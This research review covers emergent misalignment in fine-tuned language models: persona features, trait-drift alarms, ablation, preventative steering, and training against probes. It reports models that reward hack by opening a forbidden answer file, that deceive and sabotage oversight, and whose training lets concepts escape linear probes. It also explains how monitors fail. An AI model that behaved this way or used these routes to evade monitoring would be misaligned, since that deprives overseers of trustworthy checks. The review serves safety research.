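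A persona vector requires someone to name the trait first. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, then ranked the features by how much their activation on 44 questions had risen after fine-tuning. By steering with the top 1,000, they identified ten that strongly misaligned the original model when added and reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

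The most powerful of these, which the team called the toxic persona feature, had the tenth-largest rise. It responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and in chats to prompts for the model to play a character without limits. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had used many of the same models to find the feature. Their measurements of training loss are better evidence for the character explanation. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona lowered its loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Activating the feature therefore helps a model fit incorrect advice even if nothing else in the model changes.

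Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the data was incorrect, although measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. They suggest that monitoring the feature could reveal problems earlier than behavioural tests. But each mixture produced a separate finished model, so the experiment shows only that the feature responds to a smaller share of incorrect data than measured misalignment does. It does not show that the feature rises first during a training run.

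A reading like this could be a false alarm, or the behavioural test could be missing something. The test probably did miss something in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating at programming tasks, such as skipping the unit tests. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than a control model's. Further tests found that the cheating model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

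The paper includes training curves for one supervised run and one reinforcement-learning run. The supervised run became misaligned in substantially fewer steps, but this is weak evidence about which method is riskier, because the reinforcement-learning experiments used o3-mini, the supervised ones used GPT-4o, and a step may involve very different amounts of data in the two methods. It is plausible that supervised training would take fewer steps, since a supervised example specifies every word of the answer while reinforcement learning supplies only a score.

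Training can also reverse the misalignment quickly. Starting from a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code, the team fine-tuned one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. After 35 steps, misalignment had fallen to 0.1% in the first and 0.5% in the second. The toxic persona feature fell too, but it stayed above its original level in the copy trained on health advice, which was also more likely to write insecure code than the other copy. Similarly, the repaired models in *Conditional misalignment* passed the standard test but misbehaved again when a prompt mentioned coding. Measuring the toxic persona feature in such models would show whether it can detect an incomplete repair.

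### Trait-space monitoring

Nghiem and colleagues designed their alarm to follow a run from beginning to end. It works as follows.

1. In the starting model, find one direction each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. All seven come from the same layer, which the researchers chose by testing where steering had a strong effect without making the answers incoherent.
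2. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, measure the drift along each direction on the same 115 neutral prompts. Divide by the length of the original average activation, because activations differ in scale by a factor of about 80 between models.
3. In a set of calibration runs, also grade the model's answers at each checkpoint to get its misalignment rate.
4. Fit a regressor that predicts this rate from the seven drifts. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each model gets its own.
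5. In new runs, raise the alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

They calibrated the alarm on insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics and a mostly harmless mixture that included some answers to harmful requests. They then tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences chosen for their sinister associations. The alarm had an AUROC of 0.989 and did better than alarms based on other internal measurements:

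| Measurement used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Drift along one main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total movement of activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The results also depend on the regressor. A linear regressor given the same seven drifts missed 16.6% and flagged 21.1%. With a random forest, the persona vector missed 14.7% and flagged 8.4%. The choice of traits also mattered, since seven directions for traits like humour and formality missed 36.9%.

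The main axis in the table is the weighted combination of the seven traits that varies most between runs. It accounts for 78.6% of the variance, and models that drift along it mostly lose harmlessness and helpfulness while gaining power-seeking. Drift along this axis isn't enough on its own to predict how often a model gives misaligned answers. Two LLaMA 3.1 8B models, one trained on insecure code and the other on subtle misinformation, both drifted by about 0.49, but the first gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the second 29.2%. A weighted sum can be the same for a large loss of harmlessness as for a smaller loss combined with a gain in power-seeking. The seven separate drifts differed between the two runs, and the regressor could use those differences.

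The false-alarm rate comes from a fairly easy test. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 came from runs on number sequences, where the models' activations moved little and no run became dangerous. The other 95 came from runs that did become dangerous, and these included all five false alarms. Those five came before the model crossed the 6% line, so they could just as well count as early warnings.

The matched runs on sports advice were a harder test of the alarm. LLaMA drifted 72% as far when trained on safety-conscious answers as when trained on reckless ones, yet across the four models the alarm flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints. It missed 6.2% of dangerous ones, all with misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%. These results are the most convincing evidence that the alarm detects something more specific than change in general.

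In the main test, the alarm fired at or before the behavioural crossing in 20 of 24 dangerous runs, but its average lead was only 0.4 steps. So the alarm can reveal misalignment roughly as it develops, but rarely beforehand.

### Where the alarm needs recalibrating

With LoRA, drift builds up over about 60 steps, but with full fine-tuning it reaches its full size by the first reading, at step 10, so its size no longer shows how far the run has progressed. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the LoRA alarm to fully fine-tuned models without adjusting it, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of at least 0.92.

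The alarm transferred unevenly to larger models. It worked well on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, but when it used a random forest, it missed every dangerous checkpoint in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Recalibrating it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. Even paraphrasing the prompts that define the seven traits raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8%, though it barely affected AUROC. Shire and Kim found the same pattern in safety probes, whose thresholds went out of date while their rankings stayed accurate.

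Recalibrating the alarm requires training runs in which the model became misaligned. When the three harmful-advice datasets were removed from an expanded calibration set, the alarm missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. Removing the reckless sports answers as well raised the miss rate to 68%. A developer who has never seen a model become misaligned in a given setting can't expect this alarm to detect misalignment there.

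### Does the persona exist before fine-tuning?

An internal measurement can warn of misalignment even if no one knows what it detects. Nadaf tried to establish the cause by intervening on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model first wrote answers under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then fed each answer back twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the answer was the same both times, any difference in the activations came from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including code and sports, and extracted a four-dimensional subspace from each. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score about 0.0008.

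Fine-tuning on bad advice normally produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout training, the rate fell to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

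The injection result is strong evidence that something already in the model can cause broad misalignment. It doesn't show that pretraining put it there, because the starting model had already been trained to follow instructions. (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found directions for character traits very early in OLMo-3's pretraining, which makes an early origin plausible.)

The removal result is harder to interpret because the model also stopped giving bad advice in the domain it had trained on, with its score for the narrow task falling from 0.902 to 0. If a model never learns the bad advice, it has nothing to generalise. Nadaf points out that the narrow score uses the same alignment scale as the main result, so the two would tend to fall together. The random control is also imperfect, since it matched the number of dimensions removed but not the share of the activations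 removed. Removing the persona subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other mechanisms, or the intervention may be weaker after training.

Nadaf also looked for the effect in the first update. A single step on insecure code shifted the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more than a step on the same code with an educational framing. But in the comparison corrected for gradient size, a step on ordinary chat shifted it more than a step on either kind of code. After full training runs, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on educational code. The first step may help show how the effects of training start to spread beyond its topic, but it would be a poor warning sign of misalignment.

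### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, accept that the persona exists and argue that the training method affects whether a model uses it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in two ways and measured the share of misaligned answers:

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75% | 0.12% |
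| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.0% |

Four more seeds gave averages of 3.4% and 0.3% for insecure code. Nghiem and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning moved activations in much the same direction, possibly because they compared the methods on dangerous runs with harmful advice, where both cause misalignment.

To find a direction for the misaligned persona, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the average activation for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. LoRA training on insecure code moved the model towards this direction (a cosine of 0.11), while full fine-tuning moved it away (−0.10). However, full fine-tuning on secure code moved it away by about the same amount, so the reversal had little to do with the code being insecure. The sign also depended on the text used for the measurement. On a separate set of answers, every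 version of the instruct model moved away from the persona, though full fine-tuning still moved it furthest. A monitor that relied on the sign would therefore have classified the same LoRA model as unsafe on one set of text and safe on the other.

Their explanation is that LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so training draws on the existing persona, whereas full fine-tuning can learn the skill directly. In support of this, misalignment fell from 10.4% with the smallest LoRA update (rank 1) to 1.3% with a much larger one (rank 64). But the larger updates also fitted the training data better, and the comparison used one seed. Misalignment did not fall in this way in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, where it was low at every rank.

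GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are counterexamples. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, report that OpenAI's fine-tuning service updates all the weights of both models, and fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned both. Drake and Eberstadt anticipate this objection and suggest that insecure code may lie closer to the persona in GPT-4o than in Qwen. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that, and Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of distance was only weakly informative even in Qwen.

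Their checkpoints show that the model didn't pass through a phase of broad misalignment that later training hid. During full fine-tuning on insecure code, broad misalignment never exceeded 0.75%, while the share of answers containing insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% by step 67. The internal evidence for the same conclusion is less direct. They reduced the final weight update to its largest components and found that even these moved activations away from the persona, but the components of a finished update don't show the order in which the model learned them. Measuring the persona direction at each checkpoint would be a better test.

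One of the five LoRA seeds complicates using activation shifts as an alarm for misalignment. It produced a model that was no more misaligned than its secure-code control (0.12% each), yet its activations had moved more than three times as far towards the persona. The eight test questions may have failed to draw out misalignment, or the drift may never affect behaviour.

### One persona or several?

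Nadaf found that three models, trained separately on medical, financial and sports advice, had moved in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90). Drake and Eberstadt estimated persona directions for the same three kinds of advice and for code, and found cosines of only 0.03 to 0.27 between them. Directions from separate runs on code alone had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the low cosines.

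Much of the disagreement probably arises because activations vary mostly along a few axes, which makes many directions look alike. When Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this, the cosine similarity between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Nadaf instead subtracted the movement that all three models had in common, and the similarity remained.

Interventions are more informative than either number. Removing the persona direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, using that model's own direction, cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, but removing the direction from the code model did not reduce misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also built a persona vector with Chen's procedure, without using any misaligned model. Adding it made all three models they tried more misaligned, but removing it from the medical model did not reduce misalignment. A direction can therefore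 cause misalignment when added without being the one a particular fine-tuned model relies on. This is a problem for any monitor based on a single persona vector, and it may be one reason the seven traits worked better.

### Is there a sudden internal transition?

An earlier study by Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp turn in the LoRA weights as misalignment began. That would be an ideal warning sign, because it requires no prompts, labels or chosen traits. *An Emergent Mirage* describes an attempt to reproduce it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers alternated between risky and safe financial advice and measured how sharply the weights w changed course at each step:

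turnₜ = cos(wₜ₋₅ − wₜ, wₜ₊₅ − wₜ)

A value of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and 1 means they have reversed direction. The value spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and no similar spike appeared in the later phases. Gradient norms were no more useful.

This is good evidence against relying on a sharp turn in the weights, but it doesn't bear on gradual drift in the activations, which the study didn't measure. If the weights moved in a straight line towards misalignment, this formula would give −1 throughout, even though the activations could drift further along a trait direction at every checkpoint.

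The paper also suggests that emergent misalignment may partly reflect artefacts in the data. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model permanently, since further training on risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Length therefore explains the apparently lasting cure, but not the original misalignment, which the team reproduced, so the paper's broader conclusion needs more support. Still, anyone comparing good and bad training data should check the lengths, because a difference in length could itself cause internal drift.

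### A loss of distinct characters

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 characters, with each character answering every question ten times. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers also became less consistent when the same character answered the same question again. It showed no clear loss of general knowledge and followed simple instructions perfectly, so a general decline in ability probably doesn't explain the result.

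For internal evidence, they turned to Qwen3-235B, whose activations are open to inspection. They ran 1,000 character descriptions through it and calculated the participation ratio, which, like RankMe, estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th axis. Moving every character's activation by the same amount leaves PR unchanged, so such a shift, even towards a darker persona, can't lower it. At the last layer, training on insecure code lowered PR by 10.5% relative to the original model, while training on secure code lowered it by about 3.5%. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned models differed by only half a percentage point.

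That effect is small and comes from one training run per condition, in a model that fine-tuning had generally damaged. Qwen3's coherence score on open questions fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 45.6 after fine-tuning on secure code. The questionnaire results from GPT-4o, which stayed coherent, are more persuasive, but they are not direct evidence about its representations.

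Costa and Vicente acknowledge that collapse and a shift towards a malicious character could both happen in the same model. They compared only finished models, so they can't say whether either comes first. Researchers could test this by recording persona drift, the participation ratio and misaligned answers at every checkpoint of a harmful training run and a matched control. If drift rose while the participation ratio stayed level, that would suggest a shift in character. If the participation ratio fell before misaligned answers appeared, and only in the harmful run, collapse might serve as an early warning, which the other measurements have mostly not provided.

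## What happens when internal representations are used to guide training?

A direction that can be used to detect an unwanted trait might also help prevent it. Researchers have used such directions during training in four main ways: to filter the data, to steer the model towards the trait, to delete the trait from its activations, and to penalise or reward a probe's score. Each has a different effect on the gradients that determine how the weights change. These differences matter because steering with the wrong sign has made models considerably more misaligned.

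### Filtering the data

Filtering leaves the training procedure alone. A researcher runs every example through the model and scores it by

score(z) = a(z) · v̂

where a(z) is the average activation over the example's answer and v̂ is the unwanted direction, scaled to length one. The researcher then drops the highest-scoring examples. Their gradients disappear from the learning signal, while the gradients from all the other examples remain. Filtering therefore works only if the model learns the trait from examples that score highly.

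Sycophancy can be an exception. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied the open model OLMo 3, which becomes more sycophantic during DPO. They measured sycophancy by telling the model that its answers to factual questions were wrong and counting how often it changed them. Most of the preferred answers in the DPO data came from Qwen3-32B and most of the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth as sycophantic. Yet a language model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones.

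Removing the 30,000 preference pairs that scored highest on a sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy only slightly. Fel and colleagues suspect that the model learns sycophancy because small differences between preferred and rejected answers add up over the whole dataset, in which case there is no small set of bad examples to remove.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering sounds like the wrong thing to do. To stop a model from acquiring a trait, the developer adds the direction for that trait to its activations throughout fine-tuning,

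h′ = h + αv̂

and stops adding it when training ends. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that the added vector relieves the model of the need to move along that direction to fit the data.

As a toy example, let p be how strongly the model itself expresses the trait, starting at 0, and suppose the model fits the data best when p + α = 1. The loss is ½(1 − p − α)², so each training step changes p by an amount proportional to 1 − p − α.

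| Steering strength α | Loss at the start | Push on p at the start | Final p, with steering switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

At a steering strength of α = 1, steering produces as much of the trait as the training data contains, so the model learns none of it. Stronger steering produces more of the trait than the data contains, so training pushes the model away from it.

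Overshooting seems closer to what happens in real models. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, in which the developer trains the model with a prompt that induces the trait, then removes the prompt after training. Steering reversed the gradient along the trait direction, so training weakened the trait instead of strengthening it. Inoculation prompting brought the gradient along that direction close to zero.

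The two methods also had different effects on the loss. Inoculation prompting lowered the loss on examples that showed the trait, but steering could raise it at the strengths that protected the model. The usual explanation therefore fits inoculation prompting better than steering. In the toy model, the loss and the push both depend on how far p + α is from 1, and Grant and colleagues similarly suggest that the two effects may be different summaries of one training signal. They manipulated the gradient directly and showed that its sign along the trait direction affects whether a model acquires the trait, but they don't think this is the whole explanation.

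Inoculation also worked when Drake and Eberstadt tried it in LoRA training on insecure code. When they presented the code as a legitimate security exercise, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to none in 800. The model's movement along the persona direction fell almost to zero, as the gradient result would suggest. But the model also learned less of the narrow task, and the insecure share of its code fell from about 28% to 10%.

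### Concept ablation

Ablation deletes the direction from the activations during fine-tuning:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Later layers receive nothing along v̂ from the ablated layer, so the gradient at that layer has no component along v̂. In the toy model, ablation holds the trait at zero during training, and p never changes. The loss stays at 0.5 unless the model fits the data another way.

Drake and Eberstadt deleted the persona direction from a band of late layers while training on insecure code with LoRA, then tested the model without the deletion. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction. Across three seeds, the rates ranged from 0.8 to 2.0% for the persona direction and from 5.1 to 10.0% for a random direction. The model mostly kept the narrow skill of writing insecure code, which it did 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4%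 for a random direction. They credit the method to Casademunt and colleagues (2025), who chose directions by inspecting features and reduced misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold.

Ablation had a larger side effect in Nadaf's experiment, where it eliminated broad misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. The deleted subspace overlapped substantially with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, so ablation might simply have damaged that character. To check this, Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, and misalignment was still 0.0%.

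Where the researcher applies the projection also matters. Nadaf tried removing the persona subspace from the weight gradients instead of the activations, which kept two of the model's weight matrices from learning to write to it. The model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This is probably because a matrix's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so the output can still move within the subspace as other parts of the network change the input.

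### Steering away from a trait can backfire

In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, subtracting a fixed amount of the persona direction had the opposite effect to ablation, even though it looks like a milder form of it. They fully fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from the persona. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three seeds.

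| Steering during training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| Away from the persona | 49.7% | 28.4% |
| Along a random direction | 15.5 to 19.4% (range) | 12.0% |

Misalignment rose in every seed at both model sizes. (Nadaf quotes an earlier single-seed figure for the smaller model, a rise from 24% to 51%.) The random vectors of the same length lowered misalignment, so disruption to training can't explain the increase.

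The toy model suggests why the sign of α matters. With α = −1, the model has to learn enough of the trait to fit the data and also offset the amount subtracted. The initial push doubles from 1 to 2, and p ends at 2 instead of 1. When the developer stops steering, the model has more of the trait than ordinary fine-tuning would have produced. Preventative steering works through the same mechanism with the opposite sign.

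Ablation differs from both because it projects out the trait component at a layer instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. A model can cancel a fixed subtraction by adding more of the trait, but the projection deletes whatever it adds at that layer, so adding more gains nothing. Drake and Eberstadt explain the reversal in much the same way. In Nadaf's summary of their view, subtraction drives the persona component negative, which gives the optimiser something to compensate for.

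They also think that the training data matters. If the persona is only a shortcut, as they argue for insecure code, the model can learn the task another way when they block it. With bad medical advice, the persona is part of a solution spread across many weights, so training pushes back. They support this by measuring how strongly a small step along the persona direction changes the training loss of each fully fine-tuned model:

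| Training data | Size of the slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The order is the same in both columns, but there are only four datasets, with one seed each.

The operation probably matters more, though the evidence is confounded. Drake and Eberstadt's ablation result comes from LoRA on insecure code, while the reversal comes from full fine-tuning on medical advice. However, Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt also used ablation at two other model sizes, with a different fine-tuning method from Nadaf's, and that misalignment fell at both sizes. Running ablation and both kinds of steering on the same model and data would settle the question.

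They tried steering towards the persona while fully fine-tuning the larger model on insecure code. Misalignment stayed at 0.50%, the same as without steering. They take this to mean that pushing a model along a direction during training can't install the behaviour. But we would also expect this result from preventative steering, since there was hardly any misalignment to prevent.

### Penalising or rewarding a probe's score

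A developer can also put the probe's score, g, into the training objective. When the model generates its own text, the gradient of the average score has two parts:

∇E[g] = E[g ∇log p(text)] + E[∇g]

The first part of the gradient changes how likely the model is to write text that the probe scores highly. The second changes the activations so that the same text gets a different score. Training can therefore reduce a penalty that uses the second part without changing what the model writes. Developers can drop this part by treating the score as a fixed number when they calculate the gradient.

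Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried one method of each kind on Gemma-3-1B. In supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, they added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. The training text was fixed, so training could lower this penalty only by changing the activations. The share of toxic answers rose from 22% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 35% with the penalty. In the other method, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and DPO trained it to prefer the one with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. Toxicity fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when an ordinary text classifier chose the pairs.

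Surprisingly, training on the probe's preferences damaged probes less than training on the classifier's did. Freshly trained probes had an AUROC of 0.926 in the first model and 0.770 in the second. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell the pairs apart led the model to preserve what the probe detects. The results come from a single seed and 100 test prompts, so the gap between 35% and 38% is three answers.

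### Expressing a concept and relying on it

Fel and colleagues put methods of this kind into a common form:

L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ)

where R is the ordinary task loss, ω measures how badly the model violates some rule about a concept, and λ sets how much the violation counts. The rule can be about expression or about reliance. A model expresses a concept when the concept appears in its output or activations, and relies on it when the concept affects its decision. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. With harmful requests, a model has to rely on its recognition of harm in order to refuse, but it should not express harm in its answer.

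For expression, ω is based on a probe's score, as in the previous section. To measure reliance, the researchers ask how much the decision would change if the activation moved along the concept's direction:

ω = average of (∇s(z) · v̂)²

Here z is the activation at a chosen layer and s is the output computed from it, such as the résumé's score. Suppose that score is 3 × experience + 2 × gender, with gender recorded as −1 or 1. Changing the applicant's gender changes the score by 4. The gradient along the gender direction is 2, so ω is 4. Training can reduce ω to zero by reducing the gender coefficient from 2 to zero, even if the activation still records gender.

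Some versions also multiply the gradient by z · v̂, the activation's position along the direction. Training can then lower the penalty in a second way, by making the model stop encoding the concept.

### Results on birds and sycophancy

Fel and colleagues first tested reliance penalties on Waterbirds, a benchmark of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their version, all 2,066 training images showed the bird on its matching background, so a classifier could label them all correctly from the background alone. They estimated a background direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and recalculated it every 100 steps because the model's encoding of the background could change.

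Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Penalties at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. The penalties relied on extra paired images, which supplied information missing from the training set but did not need bird labels.

They also tried finding the unwanted concept automatically. In chest X-rays, a classifier can learn to detect the drain used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapsed lung. Claude Opus 5.5 examined features from a sparse autoencoder and picked out those that looked irrelevant to the diagnosis. Training that penalised reliance on directions built from these features did as well as or better than training on balanced data in several cases, but the test included only 25 patients in each group.

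The sycophancy experiment is more relevant to language models. Here the penalty applied to how strongly the sycophancy direction affected the model's preference for one answer over the other. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the best version of the penalty kept sycophancy near its pre-DPO level while preserving nearly all the gains on six benchmarks. Preventative steering did moderately well. Filtering, inoculation prompting and subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less overall.

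The best penalty also worked in a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with λ between 0.1 and 1. These results are unusually strong for a problem that changes to the data had not solved. However, several other reliance penalties failed in the same experiment, including some that had worked on Waterbirds, so developers can't assume a penalty that works on one problem will work on another.

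### Results on reward hacking and harmfulness

For reward hacking, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and a separate file, which the instructions told the model not to open, contained the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted a probe's score from the reward:

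r′ = r − λs

where s is the attempt's score relative to other attempts at the same problem. Opening the file nearly disappeared within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96 to 98% of problems without it. Removing the cheating attempts from the training data worked in only one of three seeds, and penalising a random direction did not help.

The target was always the lowest number in the range, so some of the honest success may come from learning that pattern. The change also carried over to chess puzzles the models had not trained on, which came with a solution file they were forbidden to open. The original model opened the file in 30% of episodes, the model after ordinary reinforcement learning in 99%, and the models trained with the probe penalty in at most 0.4%.

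In the harmfulness experiments, the internal score supplied the whole reward, with a separate term to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Fel and colleagues calculated the score from a frozen copy of the original model, using the difference between mean activations on harmful and safe answers. They compared this with the method from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which sends gradients through the probe into the model's own activations. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

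| Training | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Safe prompts answered | New safe prompts answered | AUROC of original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text judge | 0.25 | 92% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Probe penalty with gradients | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |

The reward from the frozen copy almost eliminated harmful answers, but Fel and colleagues understate the side effect when they call it "a few more refusals". They chose among checkpoints that answered at least 80% of one set of safe prompts, and the selected model answered exactly 80%. It refused a third of the safe prompts that were not used to select it. The side effect was smaller in a Llama model, which answered 81% of these prompts, down from 89% before training. When training ran much longer, answers became moralising passages or repeated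 refusals, which were useless but still earned a good reward. Each setting had only one seed.

### Can the concept still be read?

A developer who trains a model on a probe's score may also want to use the probe to check the model afterwards. Whether the probe still works depends largely on whether gradients passed through the score during training.

| Measurement after training | Original probe before | Gradients through the score | No gradients through the score | Refitted probe |
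|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file calls (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

Refitted linear probes recovered nearly all of the signal in both experiments. In the sycophancy experiment, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted probe's AUROC remained perfect. When training did not backpropagate through the score, the original probes remained usable, though their error rate on Countdown rose from about 2% to at least 10%.

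A further experiment gives fairly convincing evidence that passing gradients through the model's activations degrades the probe. Fel and colleagues started with a harmfulness objective that did not pass gradients through the activations, then added a probe penalty that did. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. In a longer run with such gradients, it reached 0.30, meaning the probe usually scored harmful answers lower than safe ones. A developer who relied on the probe would have believed, for the wrong reason, that the model was becoming safer.

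How far the concept's direction rotated did not reliably predict whether the probe would fail. In Mistral, the harmfulness direction rotated by about 50 degrees when the frozen copy supplied the reward, yet the original probe still worked. The rotation was similar, up to 62 degrees, when gradients passed through the probe and the probe failed.

Instead of moving to another direction, a concept may disappear from the layer, as seems to have happened with the most accurate last-layer penalties on Waterbirds. Fel and colleagues also found that it may remain in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can detect, while later layers continue to use it. After they applied one concept-erasure method to a middle layer of the Waterbirds model, a refitted linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Concept ablation also removes information along chosen directions, so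 if a linear probe can't find a concept after ablation, that is only weak evidence that the model no longer has it.

They therefore propose five levels of checking: reuse the old probe, refit a linear probe, fit a nonlinear probe, read another layer, and have a separate model examine the input or output. Success at a later level shows that the information is still available somewhere, but not that the developer's existing monitor works.

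The tests of the refitted probes were also easier than monitoring the model in use would be. For Countdown and harmfulness, the researchers tested the probes on text that the trained model had not written, either attempts by the original model or answers from a public dataset. The results show that the trained model still represents misbehaviour when it reads examples of it. If training changed the kind of misbehaviour the model produces, the same probe might do worse on the new kind.

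### Should developers train on interpretability signals?

The case against training on internal representations rests on Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. If a developer trains a model to lower its score on a deception probe, the score may fall because the model has become honest or because it now deceives in a way the probe doesn't detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique", because the developer risks losing the tool that would have revealed the problem. Wehner and Fritz cite a study by Cundy and Gleave (2025) in which preference training with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the setup. They also cite a study by Gupta and Jenner (2025) in which reinforcement learning taught models to evade ordinary linear probes, but not some more robust designs.

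Supporters reply that outputs and data sometimes don't contain enough information to specify what a developer wants. In the sycophancy experiment, for example, neither a judge nor a filter could find the problem in individual examples. Wehner and Fritz make a similar argument about honesty, which is hard to judge from text alone. Fel and colleagues add that ordinary training already puts pressure on monitors. When developers notice reward hacking and adjust the rewards until they no longer see it, they may also be selecting for hacking that is harder to see.

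Fel and colleagues accept that training can make a concept escape a probe, but argue that researchers can study and detect the ways this happens. Their experiments support this for models of up to 32 billion parameters and short training runs. They also say that other forms of escape may exist, that longer training can make a probe less effective even when the scoring model is frozen, and that nobody knows whether the results hold for frontier models.

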